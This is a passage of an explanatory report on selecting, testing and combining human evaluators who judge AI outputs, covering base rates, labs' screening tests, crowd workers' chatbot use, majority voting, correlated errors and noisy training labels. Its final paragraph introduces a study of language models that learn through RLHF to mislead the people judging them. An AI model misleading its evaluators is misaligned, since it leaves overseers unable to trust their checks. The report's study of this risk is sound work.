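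Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common capable people are among the applicants as well as on the test. If 20% of the applicants were capable, 69% of those who passed the same test would be. If only 1% were capable, which is closer to the share of all adults who clear a 95% bar on hard material, 8% of those who passed would be. Where the developer advertises therefore matters a lot. To get from 32% to 69% with the original applicants, the developer would need a much better test, one that only about 2% of unsuitable people passed.

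A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that unsuitable people who passed the first test are no more likely than other unsuitable people to pass the second. It would remove nine in ten of the 95 unsuitable people and keep nine in ten of the 45 capable ones, so 81% of those left would be capable. But the two tests together would reject about 10 of the 50 capable applicants, a serious loss when such people are scarce.

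Real tests are rarely that independent. Someone who is quick at multiple-choice questions may do well on both, whether or not they can judge a chatbot's answer. If the same researchers wrote both tests, they probably left out the same skills. Anyone who had a chatbot answer the first test can also have it answer the second. If one in five of the unsuitable applicants did that, and the chatbot passed each test 90% of the time, capable people would make up 15% of those who passed the first test and only 20% of those who passed both. If the developer held the second test in person, so that the chatbot was no help, they would make up 62% of those who passed both.

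The calculation is too harsh in one way, because it sorts people into capable and incapable when skill runs along a scale. Many of those who pass by luck will be only slightly below the required level, and hiring someone who is right 93% of the time instead of 95% usually does little damage. Someone who passed only by using a chatbot could be far less accurate.

### What each tool measures

| Tool | What it measures | How it fails |
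|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Past study or work in a field | Weak evidence of careful reading, and online applicants can exaggerate |
| General ability tests | Reading, numeracy and reasoning | They miss specialist knowledge, and a chatbot can take an unsupervised test |
| Work samples | Performance on a small piece of the job | Applicants may try harder than they will later, and a capable person has to mark the work |
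| Known-answer items | Accuracy on outputs whose correctness someone has already established | They are costly to prepare and may be easier than the real work |
| Agreement with other evaluators | How closely a person's judgements match everyone else's | It rewards people who share the common mistake |

Credentials may be most useful for raising the share of qualified candidates before any testing. A developer who considers only lawyers for the boiler question excludes most people who couldn't know the statute. But somebody has to check the credentials and the work. Futurism describes a program that the data-labelling company Scale AI ran to train Google's AI systems. The program was supposed to employ experts in their fields, but according to internal documents obtained by *Inc.* magazine, contributors flooded it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information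 and text from a chatbot.

A work sample is the screening test closest to the job, provided that applicants do the work of an evaluator. Many developers have asked applicants to write a good answer, but an evaluator mostly has to notice what is wrong with a good-looking answer from a model, and people who write good answers may not be good at this.

Known-answer items measure accuracy more directly. A developer can use them in a hiring test or mix them unmarked into the daily work, where evaluators can't make a special effort for them. But somebody has to establish the answers first, which is easiest when the outputs are easy to judge. An evaluator who gets 97% of the known-answer items right may do much worse on outputs for which nobody could establish the answer in advance.

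Measuring how often evaluators agree with each other is cheap because it needs no answer key. Suppose that in a batch of ten comparisons, 90% of evaluators choose correctly on each of the first nine, but 70% choose wrongly on the tenth because they share a misconception, as in the earlier price example. An evaluator who is always right will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 84% of the time. One who is right on the first nine but shares the misconception will agree 88% of the time. A developer who dismissed evaluators with the lowest agreement would therefore dismiss the better of these two first.

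Coyne suggests that vague instructions from the developer may also partly explain low agreement. If the developer asks only for outputs that are helpful, truthful and harmless, one evaluator may apply what they take to be company policy while another applies their own standards or the community's.

Some pairs of outputs are so similar that neither is clearly better. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that low agreement between evaluators complicated quality control for Scale AI, which supplied them. They also called it "perilous" to test a model with the same group of people whose judgements had trained it, because a good result may show only that the model has learned that group's quirks. A developer who takes this advice has to find a second group of capable people for testing.

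### What OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic tested for

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the InstructGPT researchers hired contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. Applicants flagged sensitive text, such as violent or political content, and ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers looked for an average grade of 6, in addition to the 75% agreement mentioned earlier, but made the final choice subjectively.

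The screening was meant to find people who would notice sensitive content and respond to it well. None of the four criteria was designed to show whether an applicant could find an error in a hard calculation or a legal argument. Still, about nine in ten of the 19 evaluators who answered a survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

Meta's process, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes, had four tests:

1. A timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style took 50 minutes. Applicants needed 90% on the first part to continue.
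2. Applicants answered 42 questions about sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, including two writing exercises. They had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
3. Applicants graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with the researchers on more than 26.
4. Applicants wrote responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4.

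The first test is a general ability test, similar to the literacy part of the Survey of Adult Skills, and the last is a work sample for people who write training examples. The 31-question test is closest to an evaluator's job, but it is too short to sort people precisely. By a simple binomial calculation, someone who would agree with the researchers 90% of the time in the long run has an 81% chance of passing, while someone who would agree 80% of the time still has a 23% chance. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 86, the chances would be 93% and 8%.

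OpenAI and Meta both marked an applicant's ranking correct if it matched the researchers' ranking. This method suits choosing evaluators who are supposed to extend the designers' judgement, but it can't identify people who know more than the designers, because an applicant who corrects a researcher's mistake loses a mark.

Meta also had content managers review the work afterwards. They approved responses that fitted the conversation, followed the instructions, contained no writing errors and avoided harmful content. They could correct small faults themselves, and they sent bad work back with comments. Factual accuracy was not one of the approval criteria, although Meta had told the people who wrote the responses to be truthful.

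Anthropic instead chose workers by the quality of their conversations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) invited experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to talk to their models and choose between replies. About 20 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers selected among those 20 on this basis. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies, and spot-checking someone's writing was easier than checking their choices.

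Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement. When they measured it later, the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, not far above chance. Some of that gap could reflect reasonable differences about what is helpful. But the workers also often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking, so the workers weren't failing at an assigned task. Still, the result shows that screening people for good conversation doesn't reliably find those who check facts. The 20 workers who did most of the work each accounted for about 4% of the data on average, so choosing even one poor evaluator could matter.

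### The move towards specialists

A more recent project, *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), needed people who could find mistakes in detailed descriptions of video clips. Untrained people often confuse a zoom, in which only the lens changes, with a camera that moves forward. The researchers considered only applicants with experience in fields such as filmmaking or motion design, and gave them six rounds of multiple-choice exams covering more than 150 videos. They kept the top 3% of over 600 applicants, or roughly 20 people.

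Those people then had a month of paid training, during which they could challenge any official answer they thought was wrong. The best of them then studied expert critiques of 100 descriptions that the researchers had written and checked. Once the work began, a reviewer checked each critique and earned a bonus for valid corrections. Evaluators earned a bonus for work without errors and could appeal to the researchers.

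Cen and colleagues also measured the effect of the reviews by training a model on the evaluators' critiques and testing whether it could distinguish a corrected description from the original draft. The model succeeded 73% of the time when trained on unreviewed critiques and 90% when trained on reviewed ones. The evaluators had been strictly selected and extensively trained, but a second person still found enough mistakes in their critiques to make a large difference.

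This worked partly because most of the questions had definite answers. A careful person can see in the clip, for example, whether the camera moved. A developer would find it much harder to write six rounds of exams for evaluators of research plans or legal opinions.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the most visible move towards specialists. It laid off at least 500 generalist "AI tutors", who labelled data for its Grok chatbot, on 12 September 2025, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. At the same time, it announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Pavithran, in *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, reports that before the layoffs the company had staff take tests that would determine their future there. The subjects included science, coding, finance and medicine, along with Grok's personality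 and the safety of its content.

By the following spring, xAI was looking for bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company paused this hiring in early June, and that rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms instead. One problem, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, was that the human resources department had too many applicants to process efficiently. The Grok training team still had hundreds of subject experts that month, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

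The reports give no pass marks, and they don't compare how accurately the generalists and the specialists judged Grok's answers. They are good evidence that xAI wanted specialists, but not that the specialists improved the feedback. The large number of applicants also suggests that screening can be a bottleneck, since someone has to test everyone who applies.

### Speed and fatigue

A person who passes every test may still do poor work later, partly because of how they are paid. At $1 per comparison, an evaluator who takes four minutes over each one earns $15 an hour, while one who skims each in a minute earns $60. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

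Hourly pay removes the reason to rush but doesn't prevent tiredness or boredom. Six of the 19 InstructGPT evaluators who answered the survey found the work repetitive, although nearly all 19 enjoyed it. A 50-minute hiring test can't show how carefully someone reads in the seventh hour of a shift.

Known-answer items spread through the day could reveal a decline in an evaluator's accuracy, but slowly. Suppose an evaluator judges 200 outputs a day and one in twenty has a known answer. The developer gets ten results a day and needs two working weeks to collect 100, roughly the number needed to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80%. By then the evaluator has judged 2,000 outputs. Combining all evaluators' results by hour of the day would reveal a general decline much sooner, but not which evaluators had become less accurate.

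### Handing the work to a chatbot

An evaluator in a hurry can also paste the task into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task and estimated from their typing and the finished text that 33 to 46% had used a language model. Chatbots summarise well, so the rate for other work could have been lower.

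Two years later, the rate varied widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran short surveys about drones and privacy with 250 participants in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, pasting and switching browser tabs, and counted anyone who seemed to have used a chatbot for at least one written answer. The share was under 10% on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Everyone in the study had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so a good rating was almost useless as a screen on Mechanical Turk.

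Simple remedies had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone did, but few participants had used it even without that request. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers fell. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Still, the gap between the two sites was so wide that the choice of platform clearly mattered.

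Other evidence also favours Prolific. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), detection software classified all 456 comments from Prolific participants as entirely human. The paper cites a study in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a check involving a video, compared with 17% of AI agents. The video check is good evidence that few accounts were fully automated, but it can't rule out a real person watching the video and then copying answers from a chatbot.

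A clean result from detection software should carry less weight, because several studies that Xu and Malkin cite found such software unreliable, especially on short texts. Researchers often rely on their own impressions instead. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers reported seeing AI-written ones. Of those 44, 64% had judged by a writing style that seemed like AI, and 39% had rejected the work. Some of the rejected work may have come from people who simply write in a polished way.

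The problem has probably grown since chatbots became common. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in the studies from after 2022 than in the earlier ones.

All these people were writing text. An evaluator who compares two outputs may only click on one of them, so there is no writing style to examine. Clicking also takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so evaluators gain less from using a chatbot unless the outputs are long or difficult. The measured rates can't be applied directly to evaluators, and the risk of chatbot use is probably greatest on the hard outputs, where a developer most needs human judgement.

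Developers pay human evaluators for an independent check, which they don't get if an evaluator submits a chatbot's verdict. That verdict may well be better than the evaluator's own, but the developer could have asked the chatbot directly at a much lower price. If many evaluators consult the same chatbot, they will all make its mistakes. A developer could look for chatbot use by including known-answer items that popular chatbots get wrong. An evaluator who does well on the other items but repeatedly makes the same mistakes as one chatbot has probably been using it.

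### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make competence a legal requirement for people who oversee AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for loans. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

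The Act does not define the competence overseers need, and it sets no qualification, test or minimum accuracy for them. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, it requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. It sets no minimum accuracy for these people either.

These rules concern people who oversee a system in use, not the evaluators whose judgements trained it. Article 10 requires appropriate practices in work such as labelling the data used to train high-risk systems, but it sets no standard of competence for the labellers. Most of the screening that AI developers do is therefore voluntary.

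The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications has until December 2027 to appoint competent overseers. It will have to decide for itself whether a day's training is enough, or whether to measure how many of the system's mistakes the overseers catch.

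## Combining judgements and what weak evaluators cost

A developer who can't find enough excellent evaluators might hire many ordinary ones and let them vote. How well this works depends on how often each evaluator is right and whether they make the same mistakes.

### How a majority can beat its members

The mathematics of combining judgements goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who studied majority decisions in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that every voter has the same chance p of choosing it, and that voters make their mistakes independently.

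Take three evaluators who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, depending on who is wrong, and each has a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%. The majority is therefore right 21.6% + 43.2% of the time, or about 65%. The same counting gives these results for larger groups:

| Evaluators | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
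|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As the group grows, the share of correct votes gets closer to p, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right if p is above half and almost certain to be wrong if p is below half.

Combining judgements improves accuracy slowly when the evaluators are weak. It takes a majority vote of 41 people who are each right 60% of the time to match one person who is right 90% of the time. Giving everyone an equal vote can also waste the good evaluators a developer already has. If two people at 60% join one at 90%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two can outvote the expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that new members can outvote the mistakes of existing ones, but less competent members lower the group's average competence.

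### When the wrong answer looks better

An evaluator can do worse than a coin toss when the wrong output is more attractive. In the earlier price example, 70% of evaluators chose the agreeable wrong answer, so each had a 30% chance of being right. A majority vote among eleven such evaluators would be right only 8% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask just one.

Evaluators who are right about most outputs can still all be misled by the same one, so high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a vote will help with a particular output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trial in which a witness seems honest but is lying. The jurors may be good judges of most cases, but they all hear the same false testimony, and so would any jurors added to the panel.

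Shared errors are easy to see in AI models because researchers can give many models the same test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

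### How many independent evaluators a crowd is worth

Statisticians describe shared error with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one evaluator's mistake makes another's no more likely, and 1 if they always make mistakes together. In a group of n evaluators, correlation makes the variance of the share of correct votes 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be if they were independent. The group is therefore as steady as a smaller number of independent evaluators:

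effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.1, ten evaluators are worth about five independent ones, a hundred are worth about nine, and a thousand are worth just under ten. The limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation, so no number of evaluators is worth more than ten independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied the same problem for numerical estimates and found that such limits tend to be remarkably low.

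The effective number measures how steady the vote is, not how accurate it is. Two invented crowds show the difference. In the first, 90% of evaluators are right on half of the outputs and 60% are right on the other half. In the second, 80% are right on nine outputs in ten, but only 30% are right on the tenth. Both crowds have an average accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.12, so neither is ever worth more than about eight independent evaluators. But if both crowds were very large, the first would vote correctly on every output, while the second would get one in ten wrong.

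*Odds Law* (2026) proves that shared causes of error only slow the gain in a majority's accuracy from adding evaluators, provided most evaluators still tend to be right on every output. If those causes make evaluators more likely to be wrong than right on some outputs, they permanently limit the majority's accuracy. A developer therefore needs to know how often the majority is wrong as well as how strongly the mistakes are correlated.

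In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth 3.5 independent ones on a different task. Using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors.

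Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth four to six independent evaluators. This implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16 and a limit of six to twelve independent evaluators, however many people took part. But the correct answer in these data was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so any mistake that most people shared counted as correct. The estimate therefore probably overstates how independent people are.

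### Crowds against experts

The classic experiment on replacing experts with a crowd is encouraging. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected 7,000 ratings from Mechanical Turk workers for $2. The workers rated the emotions in 100 news headlines, which six experts had already rated. On average, the combined ratings of four workers matched the experts' ratings as well as one expert's ratings matched the others'. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten fell short for fear.

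The workers also judged whether one sentence followed from another. The majority vote of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items. In a task about the meaning of the word "president", nine out of ten workers correctly rejected one of the expert labels.

These tasks needed little more than ordinary reading, and crowds still do well on some work of this kind. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), proficient German speakers who had passed a qualification test labelled TikTok material for hate speech. An expert who relabelled 120 items agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other, as one would expect if many of the workers' mistakes were independent.

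The results were worse for a finer point of language. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who were native English speakers answered correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 81% for local students who had studied English but were not native speakers. Workers who said they had expertise in English did no better than the others, perhaps because the recruitment site hadn't made clear that this meant expertise in linguistics.

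Crowd workers were also less reliable than experts and AI models at judging empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared the three groups' ratings of 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The AI models agreed with the communication experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Even the experts agreed much more on whether a reply gave practical advice than on whether it showed understanding of the other person's feelings.

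### What weak labels cost in training

When evaluators' judgements serve as training data, not every verdict has to be correct, because the model learns from the average over many. One way to measure how much a label contributes is to score it +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. An evaluator with accuracy p then scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. That is 0.8 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.2 at 60% and zero at 50%.

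Averaging n labels reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so a signal a quarter as strong needs sixteen times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)². *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) derives this relationship for a simple classifier trained on labels with random mistakes.

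About 16 labels at 60% accuracy are as useful for training as one label at 90%, but it takes 41 votes at 60% to judge a single output as reliably as one 90% evaluator. The numbers differ because a 90% evaluator's verdicts on a single output are more often right and also vary less. In training, much of the noise comes from differences between outputs, and that noise remains no matter who supplies the labels.

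*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the price of crowd labels at about 1 to 10 cents each and expert labels at about $1 to $50. The table below uses the 10-cent crowd price and assumes that mistakes are random.

| Crowd worker's accuracy | Labels that match one 90% label in training | Cost at 10 cents each | Votes needed for about 90% accuracy on one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8 | $0.18 | 3 |
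| 70% | 4 | $0.40 | 9 |
| 60% | 16 | $1.60 | 41 |
| 55% | 64 | $6.40 | about 160 |
| 51% | 1,600 | $160 | about 4,100 |

A crowd whose evaluators are 60% accurate costs less than almost any expert in this price range, but at 51% accuracy it costs more than all of them. A developer who doesn't know which of these figures describes its evaluators can't tell whether a crowd or an expert would cost less.

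The crowd price also assumes quick work. At $15 an hour, 10 cents pays for 24 seconds, which is enough to read a headline but not a lease. The cost of harder work can be roughly estimated from the GPQA science questions. For evaluators who guess between two options when they don't know the answer, 2p − 1 is the share of answers they know. If experts know 53% and outsiders 12%, as estimated earlier, one expert label would be worth about 20 from outsiders. Outsiders took roughly half an hour per question, so 20 labels would take them ten hours and cost $150 at $15 an hour. A cancer specialist at $500 an hour, the highest rate that Unell and colleagues cite, earns $150 in 18 minutes.

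### Experiments with wrong labels

Reward models tolerate random mistakes fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained them on ratings after replacing different shares of the labels with random ones. On RewardBench, a test on which guessing scores 50%, accuracy was 84% with the original labels, 80% when a quarter were random and 76% when half were. It fell to 53% when all of them were random.

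In a simulation with 300,000 comparisons, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gave reward models labels that were wrong about a third of the time. The scaling pattern found with clean labels still held, though less tightly, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. By the formula above, that error rate would require about nine times as many labels, but the formula is only a guide here because the simulated mistakes were more likely when two outputs were close in quality.

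Errors may do more harm when a model is trained against a stored answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a model's accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in its training data rose. The loss was measurable even when 20% to 30% of the answers were wrong, and modified training algorithms did little to reduce it. People who write or check answer keys may therefore need to be more accurate than those who compare chatbot replies.

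Mistakes in real feedback are also spread less evenly than random replacements. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests, so the noise concentrates there. A reward model could do well on average but badly on the hard outputs that most need checking.

Software can remove some of the mistakes. Das and colleagues trained an image classifier on labels with random errors, then retrained it on only the labels that matched its own predictions. Accuracy rose by about six percentage points. In a simpler test, retraining on all of the model's own predictions helped when the two categories were far apart but not when they were close together. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspicious labels less weight. It detected most of the clear-cut mistakes in simulated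 data, but the paper concludes that no method can undo mistakes on close calls.

A shared misconception would be even harder for such methods to handle, because the correct labels would be in the minority, so they would be the ones that looked suspicious.

### Giving better evaluators more votes

A developer can also keep every evaluator but give some votes more weight than others. If evaluators make mistakes independently, the best weight for one with accuracy p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Someone at 90% gets a weight of 2.2 and someone at 60% gets 0.4, so one evaluator at 90% outvotes five at 60%. Someone at 50% gets a weight of zero, and a vote from someone at 40% counts towards the opposite answer.

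Snow and colleagues used items that experts had labelled to estimate how each worker tended to respond, and weighted the votes accordingly. This raised accuracy by about four percentage points on the sentence task and by more than three on a task about the order of events.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for combining judgements when the correct answers are unknown. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's choice, and estimates each evaluator's accuracy by comparing their judgements with those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the evaluators who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

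The benefit of weighting evaluators' judgements depends on how skill is spread among them. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) measures a crowd's quality by the average of (2p − 1)² across its members, where p is a member's probability of being right. If everyone is right 65% of the time, the quality is 0.09. If 30% of members always know the answer and the rest guess, average accuracy is still 65%, but the quality is 0.3. The second crowd needs less than a third as many labels per item, if the developer can identify who knows the answers.

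Karger and colleagues' method for combining judgements can beat a simple majority only if each person judges enough outputs. Suppose only one evaluator in ten knows the answers, the others guess, and five people judge each output. By the researchers' formula, each person must then judge more than 26 outputs. Karger and colleagues also assume that the workers are strangers who never return. A developer with regular staff can do better by testing people once and giving the best of them more work.

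Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that, given the correct answer, evaluators make mistakes independently. When they share mistakes, the method treats their agreement as evidence of skill. Kohli tried it on the nine AI judges, and it was 70.7% accurate on the main set of sentence pairs, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority and 72.2% for weighting the judges by their measured accuracy. On a second set, the weighted panel scored 77.7% and the best single judge 84.2%. Human panels share fewer errors, so they may gain more from weighting, as Snow's workers did.

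### Where to spend the next dollar

Suppose a developer has $10,000 for training labels. It could buy 100,000 crowd labels at 10 cents each with 60% accuracy, or 2,000 expert labels at $5 each with 90% accuracy. Multiplying each number of labels by (2p − 1)², where p is the accuracy, gives 4,000 for the crowd and 1,280 for the experts, so the crowd offers about three times as much signal if its mistakes are random. Spending $20,000 on the same crowd would reduce the random error further but not correct a misconception that most of its members share.

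Developers can also get more from a fixed budget by dividing it unevenly. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how many human answers to collect for each survey question when an AI model has already predicted the responses. For questions of equal importance and cost, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance that the AI predictions leave unexplained. This variance was ten times as large for the hardest question as for the easiest, which implies about three times as many answers. In the real survey, however, their method needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers than an equal split. It too addresses random variation rather than shared error.

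To look for shared errors, the developer could have an expert check a random sample of 200 outputs on which the crowd has voted, for $1,000. If the crowd's majority is wrong on 10% of them and the expert is independently wrong on 10%, they will disagree about 36 outputs. Half of these will be the expert's mistakes, so two more experts should judge all 36, for another $360. If the crowd's mistakes cluster in one kind of output, such as percentage calculations, the developer can send that kind to experts and leave the rest to the crowd.

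## Testing whether human judgement still carries information

Checking a crowd against experts works only while the experts can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. As outputs get harder to judge, experts will also start to approve wrong ones, and a developer needs to know when their approval no longer indicates whether an output is correct.

### What an approval tells the developer

A judgement is informative if knowing it changes the probability that the output is correct. If 700 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and evaluators accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, they accept 560 correct outputs and 120 wrong ones. An accepted output then has an 82% chance of being correct, compared with 70% for all outputs.

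If the evaluators accept 75% of the wrong outputs instead, the chance rises only to 71%, so the developer has paid for 1,000 judgements and learned almost nothing. If the evaluators accepted correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, the chance would stay at 70%, whatever that rate was.

The general rule uses odds, which are the chance that an output is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

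odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of correct outputs accepted / share of wrong outputs accepted).

In the first case, the odds that an output is correct are 70 to 30, or 2.33, before evaluation. The evaluators accept correct outputs twice as often as wrong ones, so the odds for an accepted output double to 4.67, a probability of 82%.

An accuracy figure can hide the little information that these evaluators' approvals carry. They are right about only 63.5% of the batch, while approving every item without reading it would score 70% but provide no information.

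Evaluators can also accept wrong outputs more often than correct ones, as in the price example. An output they approve is then less likely to be correct than one they reject.

### Finding where the two rates meet

A developer can measure both acceptance rates by planting known-answer items of rising difficulty, half of them correct and half wrong. The results might look like this (the acceptance rates are invented, and 70% of real outputs are correct at every level):

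| Difficulty | Correct items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Chance that an accepted output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 96% |
| 2 | 88% | 25% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 82% |
| 4 | 78% | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 70% |

These evaluators still accept three-quarters of the correct items at level 5, so the developer could detect the problem only from their judgements of incorrect items.

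The developer should measure the difficulty levels by testing people rather than asking a model to assign them. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All the models had difficulty identifying the hard questions, and GPT 5.4, an advanced model, tended to rate questions as easier than people found them.

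The test needs more items than most hiring tests contain. On a set that is half correct and half wrong, guessing scores 50%. A developer might want an 80% chance of detecting evaluators whose true accuracy is 60%, and at most a 5% chance of mistaking guessing for skill. The number of items is then about

[(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150.

Testing one level of difficulty takes 150 items, so testing five levels takes 750. Detecting 55% accuracy takes more than 600 items at each level.

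The judgements also have to cover different items. Thirty people who judge the same five outputs produce 150 judgements, but if one output contains a trap that misleads everybody, a fifth of those judgements will be wrong for the same reason.

If a test finds no gap between the rates at which evaluators accept correct and wrong items, the developer can say that any remaining information in their judgement is small, but not that it is zero. With 75 correct and 75 wrong items, and evaluators who accept about three-quarters of each, the margin of error on the gap is about 14 percentage points either way.

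### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

The same evaluators are much less useful when the model is nearly always right. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, evaluators who accept 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones will reject 6 wrong outputs and 198 correct ones, so about 97% of their rejections are mistaken. The same base-rate problem arises in screening applicants.

The evaluators' rejections still carry information. An expert who rechecked the 204 rejected outputs would find 6 errors, compared with about 2 in 204 outputs chosen at random. But the evaluators miss 4 other errors, and they may come to distrust their own rejections after a long run of false alarms.

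As a model improves, its evaluators must also meet a higher standard. If the model answers 99% of questions like the heat pump one correctly, evaluators who judge 95% of both correct and wrong answers accurately would flag about 59 of every 1,000 answers as wrong, and only one in six of those flags would be right. The 95% threshold is therefore lenient for checking a model that does the task better than the evaluators, although it looked demanding for finding people who could do the task.

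People may also get worse at finding errors when errors are rare. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists a loss of vigilance after repeated exposure to accurate outputs as one of the ways that human checkers fail. A test in which half of the items are wrong keeps people alert, so it may overstate how many errors they catch in a normal week. Planting errors at their real rate would avoid this, but if that rate is 1%, an evaluator would have to judge 7,500 outputs to see 75 wrong ones. A developer will probably have to choose an error rate somewhere in between.

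### An experiment in training on approval

Acceptance rates can also shift because the model has changed, even if the people have not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this, compared how well people judged models' outputs before and after reinforcement learning. The models were small even by 2024 standards, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

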